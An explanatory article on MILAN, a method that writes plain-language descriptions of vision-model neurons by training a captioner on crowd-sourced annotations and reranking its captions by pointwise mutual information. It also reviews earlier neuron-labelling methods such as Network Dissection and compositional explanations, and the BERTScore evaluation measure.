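# MILAN: describing vision neurons in plain language with human annotations and mutual information

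## How vision neurons were labelled before 2022

MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) is an interpretability method that describes in plain English what a single neuron in a computer vision model responds to, using a short phrase such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced it in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Researchers had been labelling vision neurons automatically for about five years by then, and MILAN was a response to the limits of their methods.

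### Neurons and the images that activate them

A vision model takes an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of channels. Each channel applies one small filter at every position of its input, producing a grid of numbers that are high where the input matches the filter and low elsewhere. That grid is the channel's activation map, and researchers in this field call the whole channel a neuron. In a vision transformer, a later design that cuts the image into patches, a neuron is a single unit in one of the fully connected (MLP) layers.

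Training adjusts a network's filters to improve its performance on a task, and neurons that detect particular things emerge as a by-product, without anyone choosing them in advance. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) lists three examples from earlier studies: a table lamp detector in a network trained to classify places, a bicycle wheel detector in a network trained to classify objects, and a person detector in a network trained to generate video.

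The simplest way to find out what a neuron detects is to run many probe images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. If all the top images contain lamps, "lamps" is a reasonable guess. But a picture of a lamp usually shows a table and a wall as well, so researchers also mark the region of each image where the activation exceeds a threshold. This region is the activation mask, and the top images with their masks make up the neuron's exemplar set. Hernandez and colleagues use 15 images per neuron and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of that neuron's activations. They acknowledge that these regions do not fully describe what the neuron does in the network, though earlier work had used such regions to find weaknesses in models.

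Someone still has to look at the pictures for each neuron. The last block of ResNet-152, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 neurons, and people cannot inspect whole networks that large each time a new model appears.

### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

Bau and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a labelled dataset. They merged five existing image collections into one called Broden, whose labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the full image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

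Their method, Network Dissection, treats each neuron as if it were an attempt to outline one of these concepts, and measures how good the outline is. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the neuron's activation maps. It then finds the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Activation maps are coarser than the images, so the method enlarges each map to the resolution of the labels, by interpolating between neighbouring values, and keeps the area above the threshold as the neuron's mask. For every concept it then computes the intersection over union (IoU):

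IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in the mask, the concept or both)

The intersection and the union are each summed over the whole dataset before dividing to get the IoU, excluding images with no label of the concept's category. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if their IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the neuron is labelled with the highest-scoring one.

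An invented example with two images shows the arithmetic. In a picture of cows in a meadow, the neuron's mask covers 300 pixels, of which 250 lie on grass and 30 on a cow. The whole picture has 2,000 pixels of grass and 600 of cows. The neuron does not fire on the other picture, an empty lawn with 3,000 pixels of grass.

| Concept | Intersection, meadow | Union, meadow | Intersection, lawn | Union, lawn | IoU |
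|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 250 | 300 + 2,000 − 250 = 2,050 | 0 | 3,000 | 250 / 5,050 = 0.050 |
| Cow | 30 | 300 + 600 − 30 = 870 | 0 | 0 | 30 / 870 = 0.034 |

The neuron is labelled "grass" because grass passes the cutoff and cow does not, even though the neuron did not respond to the only picture of grass alone.

A cutoff of 0.04 looks very lenient, partly because the mask covers only about 0.5% of the area by construction, which keeps scores low. If a concept fills a tenth of all pixels, a mask entirely inside it still scores only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change how many neurons count as detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable.

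They also tested whether it makes sense to label single neurons, since a network could equally well represent concepts with arbitrary mixtures of neurons. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotation replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them and loses no information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is fairly good evidence that individual neurons match human concepts better than random directions do, at least in AlexNet.

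Crowd workers accepted Network Dissection's labels less often than human descriptions. Bau and colleagues showed workers 15 images per neuron with the active patches highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. They counted only neurons for which an earlier human description had been confirmed. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Early layers respond to simple shapes, edges and textures, and Broden has few words for these. A person described one neuron as "horizontal lines", but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron cannot score well if it matches a concept that Broden lacks.

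### Combining concepts into formulas

Single-word labels from a list also poorly describe neurons that respond to several things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the masks and the IoU score but allowed the label to be a logical formula that combined listed concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron in the test network got the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

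There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best candidates at each step, in this case ten. The search starts from single concepts, extends each formula it kept by one more concept, and scores the results by IoU. It stops when the formulas reach a maximum length. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search can miss the best formula.

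For the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of the single-concept labels were misleading. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron a bullring detector, with an IoU of 0.05, because bullring was the closest single concept. The neuron detects sports grounds. Its ten-concept formula, which included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places but excluded football fields, reached an IoU of 0.17.

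Mu and Andreas then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated things. They had to read the formulas because a formula does not always name what its parts have in common. For one neuron, the search returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A person looking at the images can see that they all contain vertical rails, but Broden has no label for those.

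Like the masks, the formulas cover only a neuron's highest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that this gives an incomplete account of the neuron's behaviour. The method also still needs images already segmented into labelled regions, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that this requirement confines it mainly to convolutional neurons.

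### Features with no entry in the list

Hernandez and colleagues argued for free-form descriptions using neurons that neither Network Dissection nor Mu and Andreas's logical formulas could label properly. One neuron, in a scene classifier, fires for patches of grass near animals but not for grass without animals nearby. Network Dissection can label it "grass" or with the name of an animal. Mu and Andreas evaluated formulas pixel by pixel, so "grass AND cow" matches only pixels that are both grass and cow, and there are hardly any. An accurate label would need to express "near", a relation between regions, but Mu and Andreas had left spatial relations to future work. Another neuron fires for splashes of water. Both methods' concept lists include water, but neither has a clear equivalent for a splash.

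Adding entries would help only with features that someone had already thought of. An alternative was to have an image captioning model write the labels. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) had tried something similar in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, but they described clusters of images rather than neurons. They obtained the clusters from two models trained without labels and used an off-the-shelf captioner to caption each image. For each cluster, they then chose the caption that was closest in meaning to the others in the cluster and furthest from the captions of other clusters. This favoured specific descriptions over words like "organism", which are true of many clusters.

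They tested whether a description taught people anything by having participants read it and then choose which of two images belonged to the cluster. For most groups of clusters, the automatic captions did nearly as well as human descriptions, typically within two or three percentage points. But Hernandez and colleagues observe that these captions miss low-level visual features, the colours, edges and textures that many neurons respond to. The captioner was trained on Conceptual Captions, a dataset whose captions describe whole scenes, and it had no mask to direct it to one part of the image.

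### Comparing descriptions with human wording

Laina and colleagues chose not to score their captions by similarity to human-written ones, citing known weaknesses in the available measures. Most later work on neuron descriptions, including MILAN, did compare descriptions with human-written ones, usually with BERTScore.

Older measures of text similarity count the words that two texts share. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) show in *BERTScore* that word overlap rates "people like visiting places abroad" as a better match for "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. It then pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, as measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Precision (P) is the average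 similarity over the candidate text's tokens, recall (R) is the average over the reference text's tokens, and the usual summary is F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In principle the score can run from −1 to 1. In practice almost any two English sentences look alike to the language model, and the developers' notes on BERTScore put typical values for one common model between 0.85 and 0.95. They therefore recommend rescaling:

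rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

Here b is the average score of sentences paired at random. After rescaling, a score of 0 means that two texts are no more alike than a random pair, and 1 means that every token matches perfectly. Rescaling changes the size of the scores but not their order. On one set of translations, the average dropped from 0.9311 to 0.5758, which implies a baseline of about 0.84. With that baseline, a raw difference of 0.01 becomes about 0.06.

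Readers can easily misjudge the gap between two BERTScores if they don't know which version was used. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) compared MILAN with their own later method on output neurons whose correct labels are known. They report BERTScores, almost certainly raw, of 0.8206 for MILAN and 0.8286 for their method. The methods look about equal on these scores, but a different measure of sentence similarity gave 0.28 and 0.46 for the same descriptions.

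Hernandez and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled their scores, but they must have, because their values run from 0.01 to 0.52, far below the normal range of raw scores. Small differences are still hard to interpret. People who describe the same neuron agree with one another only at 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods may be due to phrasing.

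BERTScore compares a label with a human description without using the neuron's activations, so a label can fit the activations more closely and still score lower. When Hernandez and colleagues scored the older methods against human descriptions on four image classifiers, Network Dissection got 0.21 to 0.25 and Compositional Explanations only 0.01 to 0.03, although Mu and Andreas had found that the latter's logical formulas fit the activations better than single labels do. Hernandez and colleagues attributed the low scores to a smaller vocabulary and to complicated formulas that lowered precision. It probably also matters that people do not write descriptions with ANDs and ORs.

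MILAN, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2022, dropped the fixed list of concepts and modelled its labels on human wording. The team, from MIT, Northeastern University and Allegheny College, included David Bau and Antonio Torralba, who had worked on Network Dissection, and Jacob Andreas, who had worked on Compositional Explanations. They trained a captioner on about 60,000 descriptions that crowd workers had written for exemplar sets, and used mutual information to favour captions that fit the neuron in question over captions that would suit almost any neuron.

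## Collecting human descriptions and training a captioner on them

MILAN's captioner learned from people's descriptions of neurons, and no existing dataset had enough suitable examples. In large captioning datasets such as MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, each caption describes the scene in a single picture. Hernandez and colleagues needed descriptions of what marked regions in several pictures have in common. If a neuron responds to horizontal lines, a caption like "a man rides a horse along a beach" doesn't help, even if the neuron's mask in that picture follows the horizon. They therefore collected their own dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, and used it to train both the captioner and a language model that estimates how common each description is.

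### The seed models

Hernandez and colleagues took the regions from neurons in seven trained vision models, so that the captioner's training data would resemble what it later had to describe. Most of the models came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet (photographs sorted by the object they show) and one on Places365 (photographs sorted by type of scene).

| Seed model | Task | Training images | Layers sampled | Neurons |
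|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifying images | ImageNet | 5 convolutional layers | 1,152 |
| AlexNet | Classifying images | Places365 | 5 convolutional layers | 1,376 |
| ResNet152 | Classifying images | ImageNet | First convolutional layer, 4 residual blocks | 3,904 |
| ResNet152 | Classifying images | Places365 | First convolutional layer, 4 residual blocks | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | Generating images | ImageNet | 6 residual blocks | 3,744 |
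| BigGAN | Generating images | Places365 | 6 residual blocks | 4,992 |
| DINO | Learning image features without labels | ImageNet | First 100 units in each of 12 MLP layers | 1,200 |

These add up to 20,272 neurons and, at three descriptions each, about 60,800 descriptions. The project's web page lists 17,000 neurons and nearly 60,000 descriptions, but at three each, 17,000 neurons would have only 51,000 descriptions, so the paper's count is probably right.

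BigGAN accounts for 43% of the neurons and ResNet152 for 39%, while DINO, the only vision transformer, accounts for 6%. Unlike the others, BigGAN generates images from random numbers and takes no photographs as input, so the pictures that show what its neurons do must be ones it generated. That would mean more than two fifths of the descriptions are of synthetic images.

For each neuron, Hernandez and colleagues define the exemplar set as

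E = {x : f(x) > η}

where x is an image patch, f(x) is the neuron's activation on that patch and η is the threshold. Taken literally, this set contains every possible patch that activates the neuron strongly enough, which is far too many to list, so they kept only the top 15 images. Their threshold lets in 1% of the neuron's activations, twice the share that Network Dissection did.

Bai and colleagues add that MILANNOTATIONS ranks images by the neuron's highest activation at any one position, whereas their own method uses the average activation over the whole image. Ranking by the peak favours images in which something small activates the neuron very strongly, while ranking by the average favours images in which the neuron is active nearly everywhere. The same neuron can therefore have two different sets of top images, which people might describe differently.

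### What the workers did

Hernandez and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each task showed the 15 images for one neuron, with the active regions highlighted. In the instructions, the researchers asked workers to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions" in one sentence, without mentioning that they were describing highlighted regions. They also told workers that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things.

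Workers had up to an hour per description but needed only about 30 seconds in early trials. They earned $0.08 per description, or $9.60 an hour at that speed, which is above the US federal minimum wage. At these rates, the whole dataset took roughly 500 hours and cost about $4,900 in wages, which is cheap for its size. However, half a minute is a short time to study 15 pictures and find what they share.

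Workers needed at least 100 approved tasks on the platform and an acceptance rate of at least 95%. They also had to pass a short test in which they picked the best description for two neurons from VGG-16, a classifier outside the dataset. Hernandez and colleagues report no step that removed poor descriptions after collection, and they acknowledge that the annotations may be noisy.

In a later study, Bai and colleagues also paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.08 per response, but required more than 10,000 approved tasks and an acceptance rate above 98%. Workers rated four descriptions of a neuron and then chose the best one. In about a quarter of responses, which Bai and colleagues discarded, workers had rated another description higher than the one they chose. This suggests that experienced workers are often careless at this price, though the figure does not apply directly to writing descriptions,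 which is a different task from rating them.

Descriptions could also be too broad even when workers were careful, because workers saw only images that activate the neuron, never similar images that don't. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a neuron in AlexNet's third convolutional layer that responds specifically to text on screens. A worker described it as "text", which is accurate but misses the restriction to screens. A worker looking at 15 pictures of screens has no way of knowing whether printed pages would activate the neuron too.

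### How far three people agree

Three people often described the same exemplar set quite differently. For one neuron in ResNet152's last block, the three descriptions appear to be "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The first lists what is in the pictures, the second names their shared shape, and the third picks out a single kind of thing. The descriptions have almost no words in common, but all three people could have been looking carefully, since snakes, chains and poles are all long and thin.

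Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore. Average agreement was 0.25 for AlexNet trained on ImageNet and 0.27 for AlexNet trained on Places365. It was 0.26 and 0.24 for BigGAN trained on the same two datasets, and 0.23 for DINO. ResNet152 had the lowest agreement, with 0.21 on ImageNet and 0.17 on Places365. The researchers conclude that some models have clearer exemplars than others.

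These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline for neuron descriptions. Zhang and colleagues set the zero point of rescaled BERTScore using a million random pairs of sentences from Common Crawl, a large scrape of the web. Neuron descriptions are much more uniform than web text, since nearly all are short phrases about things visible in pictures, so two descriptions of unrelated neurons would probably score above zero. Hernandez and colleagues do not report the average score of descriptions paired at random across neurons, so an agreement of 0.2 could mean that workers partly agreed about the neuron, or mostly that they wrote in the same style.

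Bai and colleagues later compared the annotations of 103 neurons from the ImageNet version of ResNet152 with one another and with the single word "depictions", which they used as the label for every neuron. They chose only neurons for which at least two of the three annotations were fairly similar, which should make the dataset look better than it is. They measured similarity with BERTScore and with two models that turn a whole text into one vector, CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and MPNet (a sentence model).

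| Similarity measure | Between annotations of the same neuron | Between "depictions" and the annotations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine similarity | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| MPNet cosine similarity | 0.122 | 0.250 |
| BERTScore (not rescaled) | 0.848 | 0.854 |

On two of the three measures, the meaningless label "depictions" was closer to the human descriptions than they were to each other, and on the third it was about equal. Averaged over all layers, it also beat every labelling method that Bai and colleagues compared, including MILAN and their own. They concluded that MILANNOTATIONS is too noisy to serve as the correct answer when comparing methods.

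Their result is good evidence against ranking methods by small differences in similarity to these annotations. It is weaker evidence that the annotations are wrong, because the similarity measures are probably partly at fault. The MPNet score for "depictions" ranges only from 0.248 to 0.251 across the network's four blocks, although the neurons in those blocks respond to very different things. This suggests that the score mostly reflects the position of a vague word in MPNet's vector space, and would be similar for any set of short descriptions of pictures.

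*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that scoring a label against a human description is flawed even when the workers are perfectly careful, because it assumes that each neuron has one correct description. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things or to a graphical pattern that has no name, so they have no single correct description. The paper recommends measuring how well a description matches the neuron's activations instead.

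Disagreement does less harm when the annotations serve as training data. The captioner estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe exemplar set E with description d. Three different descriptions of the same set provide information about that distribution, and a model trained on thousands of such cases can learn which kinds of wording people tend to choose. But because the captioner models what people write about these pictures, if workers tend to write "text" where "text on screens" would be right, an accurate captioner will do the same.

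### Vocabulary and depth

The average description has 4.5 words, and the dataset uses 4,597 different words, compared with about 1,400 labels in Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection. Nouns make up 49% of all words in MILANNOTATIONS, prepositions 11% (about one for every two descriptions) and adjectives 9%. Some prepositions, such as "near" and "above", express relations between regions that the earlier methods could not express, though others, such as the "of" in "edges of things", do not.

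Hernandez and colleagues report that workers generally used more adjectives for layers close to the image and more nouns for layers further away. The layers closest to the image are the early ones in a classifier but the late ones in BigGAN, which produces the image at the end.

| Seed model | Adjectives, nearest layer | Adjectives, furthest layer | Nouns, nearest layer | Nouns, furthest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
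| AlexNet, ImageNet | 24.3% | 10.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 26.8% | 17.6% | 38.4% | 45.8% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 11.8% | 8.6% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 11.1% | 5.5% | 47.3% | 46.3% |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 22.8% | 7.8% | 53.6% | 52.4% |
| BigGAN, Places365 | 13.5% | 5.4% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| DINO, ImageNet | 12.7% | 9.4% | 45.7% | 52.4% |

The share of adjectives is lower in the deepest layer than in the earliest for all seven models. The pattern for nouns is less regular, with a slight drop in two models. In DINO, the share of adjectives falls to 4.4% in the fifth layer and then rises again. Part of speech is also a crude guide to content, since nouns such as "lines" and "edges" describe simple visual features.

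Even so, the trend is some of the better evidence that the descriptions carry information about neurons. Workers saw images and masks, but the form did not show which layer a neuron came from. If they had been typing more or less at random, adjectives would not have become rarer in layers farther from the image. The change also fits earlier findings, made by other means, that layers near the image respond to colours and simple patterns, and distant ones to objects and scenes.

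### Turning 15 masked images into vectors

Hernandez and colleagues built the captioner from Show, Attend and Tell, an image captioning model that Xu and colleagues published in 2015. In the original model, an encoder, usually a trained image classifier, turns one image into a list of vectors, one for each location in the image. A decoder then writes the caption word by word. Before each word, it computes a weighted average of those vectors, so different words can draw on different parts of the image.

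MILAN's input is 15 images with masks, so Hernandez and colleagues made each vector represent one whole image. The decoder, which they left unchanged, therefore weighs images against each other instead of locations.

The encoder is ResNet101, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and they kept its weights fixed throughout. Show, Attend and Tell uses only the output of the encoder's last convolutional layer, which mostly represents objects. MILAN also has to describe colours and edges, so it takes the output at five depths: the first convolutional layer and each of the four residual blocks. The captioner processes each image in four steps:

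1. It runs the image through ResNet101 and keeps the activation maps at all five depths.
2. It resizes the neuron's mask by interpolation to match the maps at each depth.
3. It multiplies every activation map by the resized mask, which sets everything outside the highlighted region to zero, and adds up what remains.
4. It joins the resulting sums, one per channel, into a single vector.

For channel c at depth ℓ, the sum is

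pool(c, ℓ) = Σ m(p) · g(p)

where p runs over all positions in the map, m(p) is the resized mask at that position and g(p) is the channel's activation there. The five depths have 64, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so each image becomes a vector of

64 + 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,904 numbers.

This equals the number of neurons that each ResNet152 contributed to the dataset, because ResNet101 and ResNet152 have layers of the same width.

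This design limits the spatial information available to the captioner, although Hernandez and colleagues do not spell this out. Summing a channel's map over the highlighted region discards the layout inside it. If the region covers two positions and a channel has the values 5 on the left and 2 on the right, the sum is 7, and it is still 7 if the values are swapped. The captioner can therefore learn about an arrangement only if some channel of ResNet101 already responds to it. Many channels do respond to arrangements, since those in deeper layers cover fairly large patches, and this is presumably how MILAN can produce a description like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". But the decoder never receives the mask itself, so it has no direct information about the region's shape or its place in the picture.

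A sum also grows with the size of the region. If a mask covers twice as much of an even texture, the channels that respond to that texture get twice the value, as they would if the texture were twice as strong. The scale of the sums also varies between layers, because the first layer's maps have 12,544 positions for a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels and the last block's have 49. The decoder's learned weights can compensate for this difference between layers, but dividing each sum by the area of the mask would have avoided both problems.

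ResNet101 processes the whole image before the mask is applied, so values inside the highlighted region also depend on the pixels around it, especially in the last block. Hernandez and colleagues wanted the captioner to use the highlighted region mostly but not exclusively. The surrounding context helps with descriptions like "grass near animals", but it can also mislead. For one DINO neuron, a worker described the highlighted regions as "the crowd", while MILAN's description was "Athletes".

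The most important consequence is probably that the captioner can describe only what an ImageNet classifier represents. ResNet101 was trained to distinguish 1,000 categories, most of them objects and animals. If two patterns look the same to ResNet101 at all five depths, training on human descriptions cannot teach the decoder to tell them apart. For example, the encoder very likely detects that a region contains writing, but little in its training required reading the words. The risk is greater for images far from ordinary photographs, such as medical scans, and Hernandez and colleagues warn that the captioner may behave unexpectedly far outside its training domain.

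The captioner receives only a neuron's 15 images and their masks. It isn't given the neuron's layer, its connections to other neurons, or its activation strengths beyond what the masks show. This makes MILAN easy to apply to new models, but two neurons with the same 15 masked images get the same description, however differently they behave on other images.

### Writing the description

The decoder is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. In MILAN, the hidden state consists of 512 numbers, and its starting value depends on the average of the 15 image vectors.

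Before each word, the decoder gives every image a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the image vectors:

s(j) = w · φ(A h + B v(j))

α(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(k)), summing over all 15 images k

c = Σ α(j) v(j), summing over all 15 images j

Here v(j) is the vector for image j and h is the current hidden state. The learned matrices A and B convert both to vectors of 512 numbers. φ is a simple nonlinear function, and w is a learned vector that reduces the result to a single score. The LSTM takes the weighted average c and the previous word, and outputs a probability for each possible next word. It stops when it produces an end marker, or after 15 steps.

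Because the weights change from word to word, the decoder can in principle describe a neuron that responds to two unrelated things. It could put most weight on the pictures of dogs while writing "dog faces" and on the pictures of cupcakes while writing "and cupcakes". Hernandez and colleagues show such a neuron, but MILAN's description of it leaves out the cupcakes.

The probability of a whole description is the product of the probabilities of its words. To take an invented case, suppose the captioner gives "yellow" a probability of 0.2 as the first word. After "yellow", it gives "objects" 0.5 and "taxis" 0.1, and after either of these the description ends with probability 0.6. Then

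p("yellow objects" | E) = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06

p("yellow taxis" | E) = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.012

The vaguer description is five times as probable. This could easily happen even if all 15 pictures show taxis, because many workers write only "objects". MILAN reranks the captioner's candidate descriptions to deal with this.

### Training the captioner

Hernandez and colleagues trained the decoder to give high probability to the words that workers had written, using the standard cross-entropy loss. They added a penalty from Show, Attend and Tell that discourages the decoder from neglecting part of its input. For each image, it adds up the weights that the image received over the whole description, and penalises the squared difference between that total and 1:

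penalty = Σ (1 − total weight on image j)², summing over all 15 images j

In the original model, this penalty spreads attention over a picture, while in MILAN it spreads attention over the exemplar set. A four-word description needs five steps, including the end marker. If all the weight goes to the same image at every step, the penalty is (1 − 5)² + 14 × 1² = 30. If all 15 images share the weight equally, each gets a total of one third and the penalty is 15 × (2/3)², or about 6.7. The training therefore favours descriptions that draw on all 15 images over ones that fit only one or two, which suits the instruction given to workers.

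The other settings guard against memorising the training data, a real danger with only about 20,000 different exemplar sets. During training, Hernandez and colleagues switched off a random half of the hidden state before each word prediction, a technique called dropout. They also set aside 10% of the training data for validation and stopped training when the score on that portion had not improved for four passes through the data, or after 100 passes at most. The score was BLEU, an older measure based on shared words, which is a slightly odd choice because they evaluated the finished system with BERTScore.

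MILAN's descriptions are shorter than people's and use a smaller vocabulary. When Hernandez and colleagues tested it on neurons held out of training, its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, against 4.5 for the workers. It used 1,002 different words across about 51,600 descriptions, while the workers had used 4,597 across about 60,800. Adjectives made up 20% of its words, twice the workers' share. These figures describe MILAN's output after reranking, so they do not isolate the captioner. Still, one would expect them from a model trained on descriptions by people who disagree, because a short, general phrase is less likely to be wrong than a specific one such as "brown snakes" or "chains, poles and animals". Bai and colleagues also suspect that noise in the dataset made MILAN's descriptions generic.

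### The description prior

Reranking also requires p(d), the probability that a person would use description d regardless of the neuron. Hernandez and colleagues estimate it with a language model trained only on the text of MILANNOTATIONS. The model is a two-layer LSTM with a hidden state of 512 numbers in each layer, and it predicts each word from the words before it. They trained it with the same dropout rate and stopping rule as the captioner, except that they monitored validation loss instead of BLEU.

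A language model trained on general text would have been a poor prior for MILAN. Phrases like "the edges of objects" are rare in ordinary English but common in workers' descriptions of neurons. The prior must assign such phrases high probability so that MILAN can lower their scores.

Which descriptions count as common therefore depends on the seed models. Hernandez and colleagues say that a description should capture what is specific about a neuron, especially relative to other neurons in the same model. But their prior compares it with neurons from all the models in the training data, and BigGAN supplies 43% of the full dataset. In a network trained only on photographs of birds, "bird heads" could fit hundreds of neurons and do little to tell them apart. It would still count as informative under the prior if it is rare in MILANNOTATIONS.

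## Choosing specific descriptions with mutual information

MILAN's captioner estimates how likely a person is to write each possible description of a neuron's exemplar set, but the most likely description is often vague. In the invented example of a neuron that responds to yellow taxis, "yellow objects" was five times as probable as "yellow taxis". Hernandez and colleagues therefore lower the score of any description that people would use for almost anything, a solution researchers had already used for the same problem in chatbots and image captioning.

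### Why the most probable caption is often vague

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network to reply to messages, using 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top reply to "what is your name?" was "I don't know", while "My name is Robert" ranked much lower among its candidates. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies to film dialogue.

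Li and colleagues attribute this partly to how common such phrases are. In their subtitles, 0.45% of sentences contain "I don't know". Another cause is that the probability of giving a specific answer is divided among many possible answers. Suppose 90% of people answer the question with a name, spread evenly over 100 names, and 2% say "I don't know". Each name has a probability of 0.9%, so "I don't know" is the most probable single answer. Even a perfect model of what people say would rank it first, so better training can't fully solve the problem as long as the system outputs the most probable answer.

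Image captioning models can even give a common caption a higher probability than a true one. In *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) took the five most frequent captions in MSCOCO's training data, such as "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard". For each test image, they kept only the captions that mentioned something absent from the picture. They then compared the probabilities that a leading captioning model gave to these wrong captions and to the captions people had written for the image. For 73% of images, at least one wrong caption was more probable than at least one human caption. This criterion is lenient, since each image has five human captions and only the least probable of them has to be less probable than a wrong one. The result is still striking because the wrong captions described other pictures entirely.

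In MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, Evan Hernandez pointed out that a network trained to classify images has many neurons that detect dogs. "Dog" may be accurate for all of them, but it doesn't distinguish them. Hernandez wanted descriptions more like "the left side of ears on German shepherds".

### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a description d and an exemplar set E, it is

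PMI(d; E) = log [ p(d, E) / (p(d) p(E)) ]

Here p(d, E) is the probability of picking a neuron with exemplar set E and having a person describe it as d. If people's descriptions had nothing to do with the pictures, p(d, E) would equal p(d) times p(E), and the PMI would be log 1 = 0.

The joint probability p(d, E) equals p(E) p(d|E), so p(E) cancels and

PMI(d; E) = log p(d|E) − log p(d)

The captioner estimates p(d|E), and the language model trained on the annotators' descriptions estimates the description prior p(d). A description gets a high PMI if it is much more probable for this neuron than for neurons in general, even if few people would write it.

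The joint probability also equals p(d) p(E|d), which gives a different form of the same quantity:

PMI(d; E) = log p(E|d) − log p(E)

When MILAN compares descriptions of one neuron, the exemplar pictures E stay the same, so p(E) is the same for every candidate. The description with the highest PMI is therefore the one with the highest p(E|d), the probability that a neuron has these exemplars given that someone described it as d. A reader could guess the pictures best from that description. If people use "dogs" equally often for 200 neurons and for no others, then p(E|"dogs") is 1/200 for each of them. If they use "dog ears" equally often for only two neurons, p(E|"dog ears") is 1/2 for each, even if they rarely use the phrase.

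This equivalence is exact only if p(d) is the true average of p(d|E) over all neurons. MILAN estimates p(d) and p(d|E) with separately trained networks that can make different errors, so in practice the equivalence is approximate.

### From chatbots to image captions

Robert Fano introduced PMI in 1961, and speech recognition researchers adopted mutual information as a training objective in the 1980s. Li and colleagues brought it to chatbots, but used it only to choose replies. They trained their models in the ordinary way, which let them adjust the penalty on common replies without retraining. If E now stands for the message and d for the reply, their score is

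log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 the score is the ordinary log-probability of the reply, and with λ = 1 it is PMI.

Li and colleagues call the second term an "anti-language model", because it penalises fluent replies as well as generic ones. A language model gives high probability to both, so subtracting its log-probability can favour ungrammatical text. In theory this should not happen when λ is below 1, because the first term should penalise an ungrammatical reply more heavily, but their models gave some ungrammatical replies too high a probability, and the score tended to select them.

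They tried two ways around this. One was to penalise only the first few words of a reply, since the ungrammatical parts tended to come later. The other was to rewrite the score, using Bayes' rule, as

(1 − λ) log p(d|E) + λ log p(E|d)

and to train a reverse model that predicts the message from the reply. The ordinary model first produced a list of likely replies, and the new score then reranked them. Replies on the list were generally grammatical because the ordinary model had chosen them.

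On Twitter conversations, reranking raised the BLEU score from 4.31 to 5.22, compared with 4.86 for penalising early words. It also more than doubled the variety of words in the replies. On film dialogue, penalising early words raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74, while reranking raised it only to 1.44. Li and colleagues explain that the ordinary model's lists for film dialogue were still full of bland replies, so there were few better ones to choose from.

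Wang and colleagues applied the idea to image captions in 2020. To avoid the difficult task of training a model to predict images from captions, they kept the version of the score that subtracts λ log p(d). But they used it only to rerank a captioner's ten most probable captions. MILAN reranks 50 candidates in the same way.

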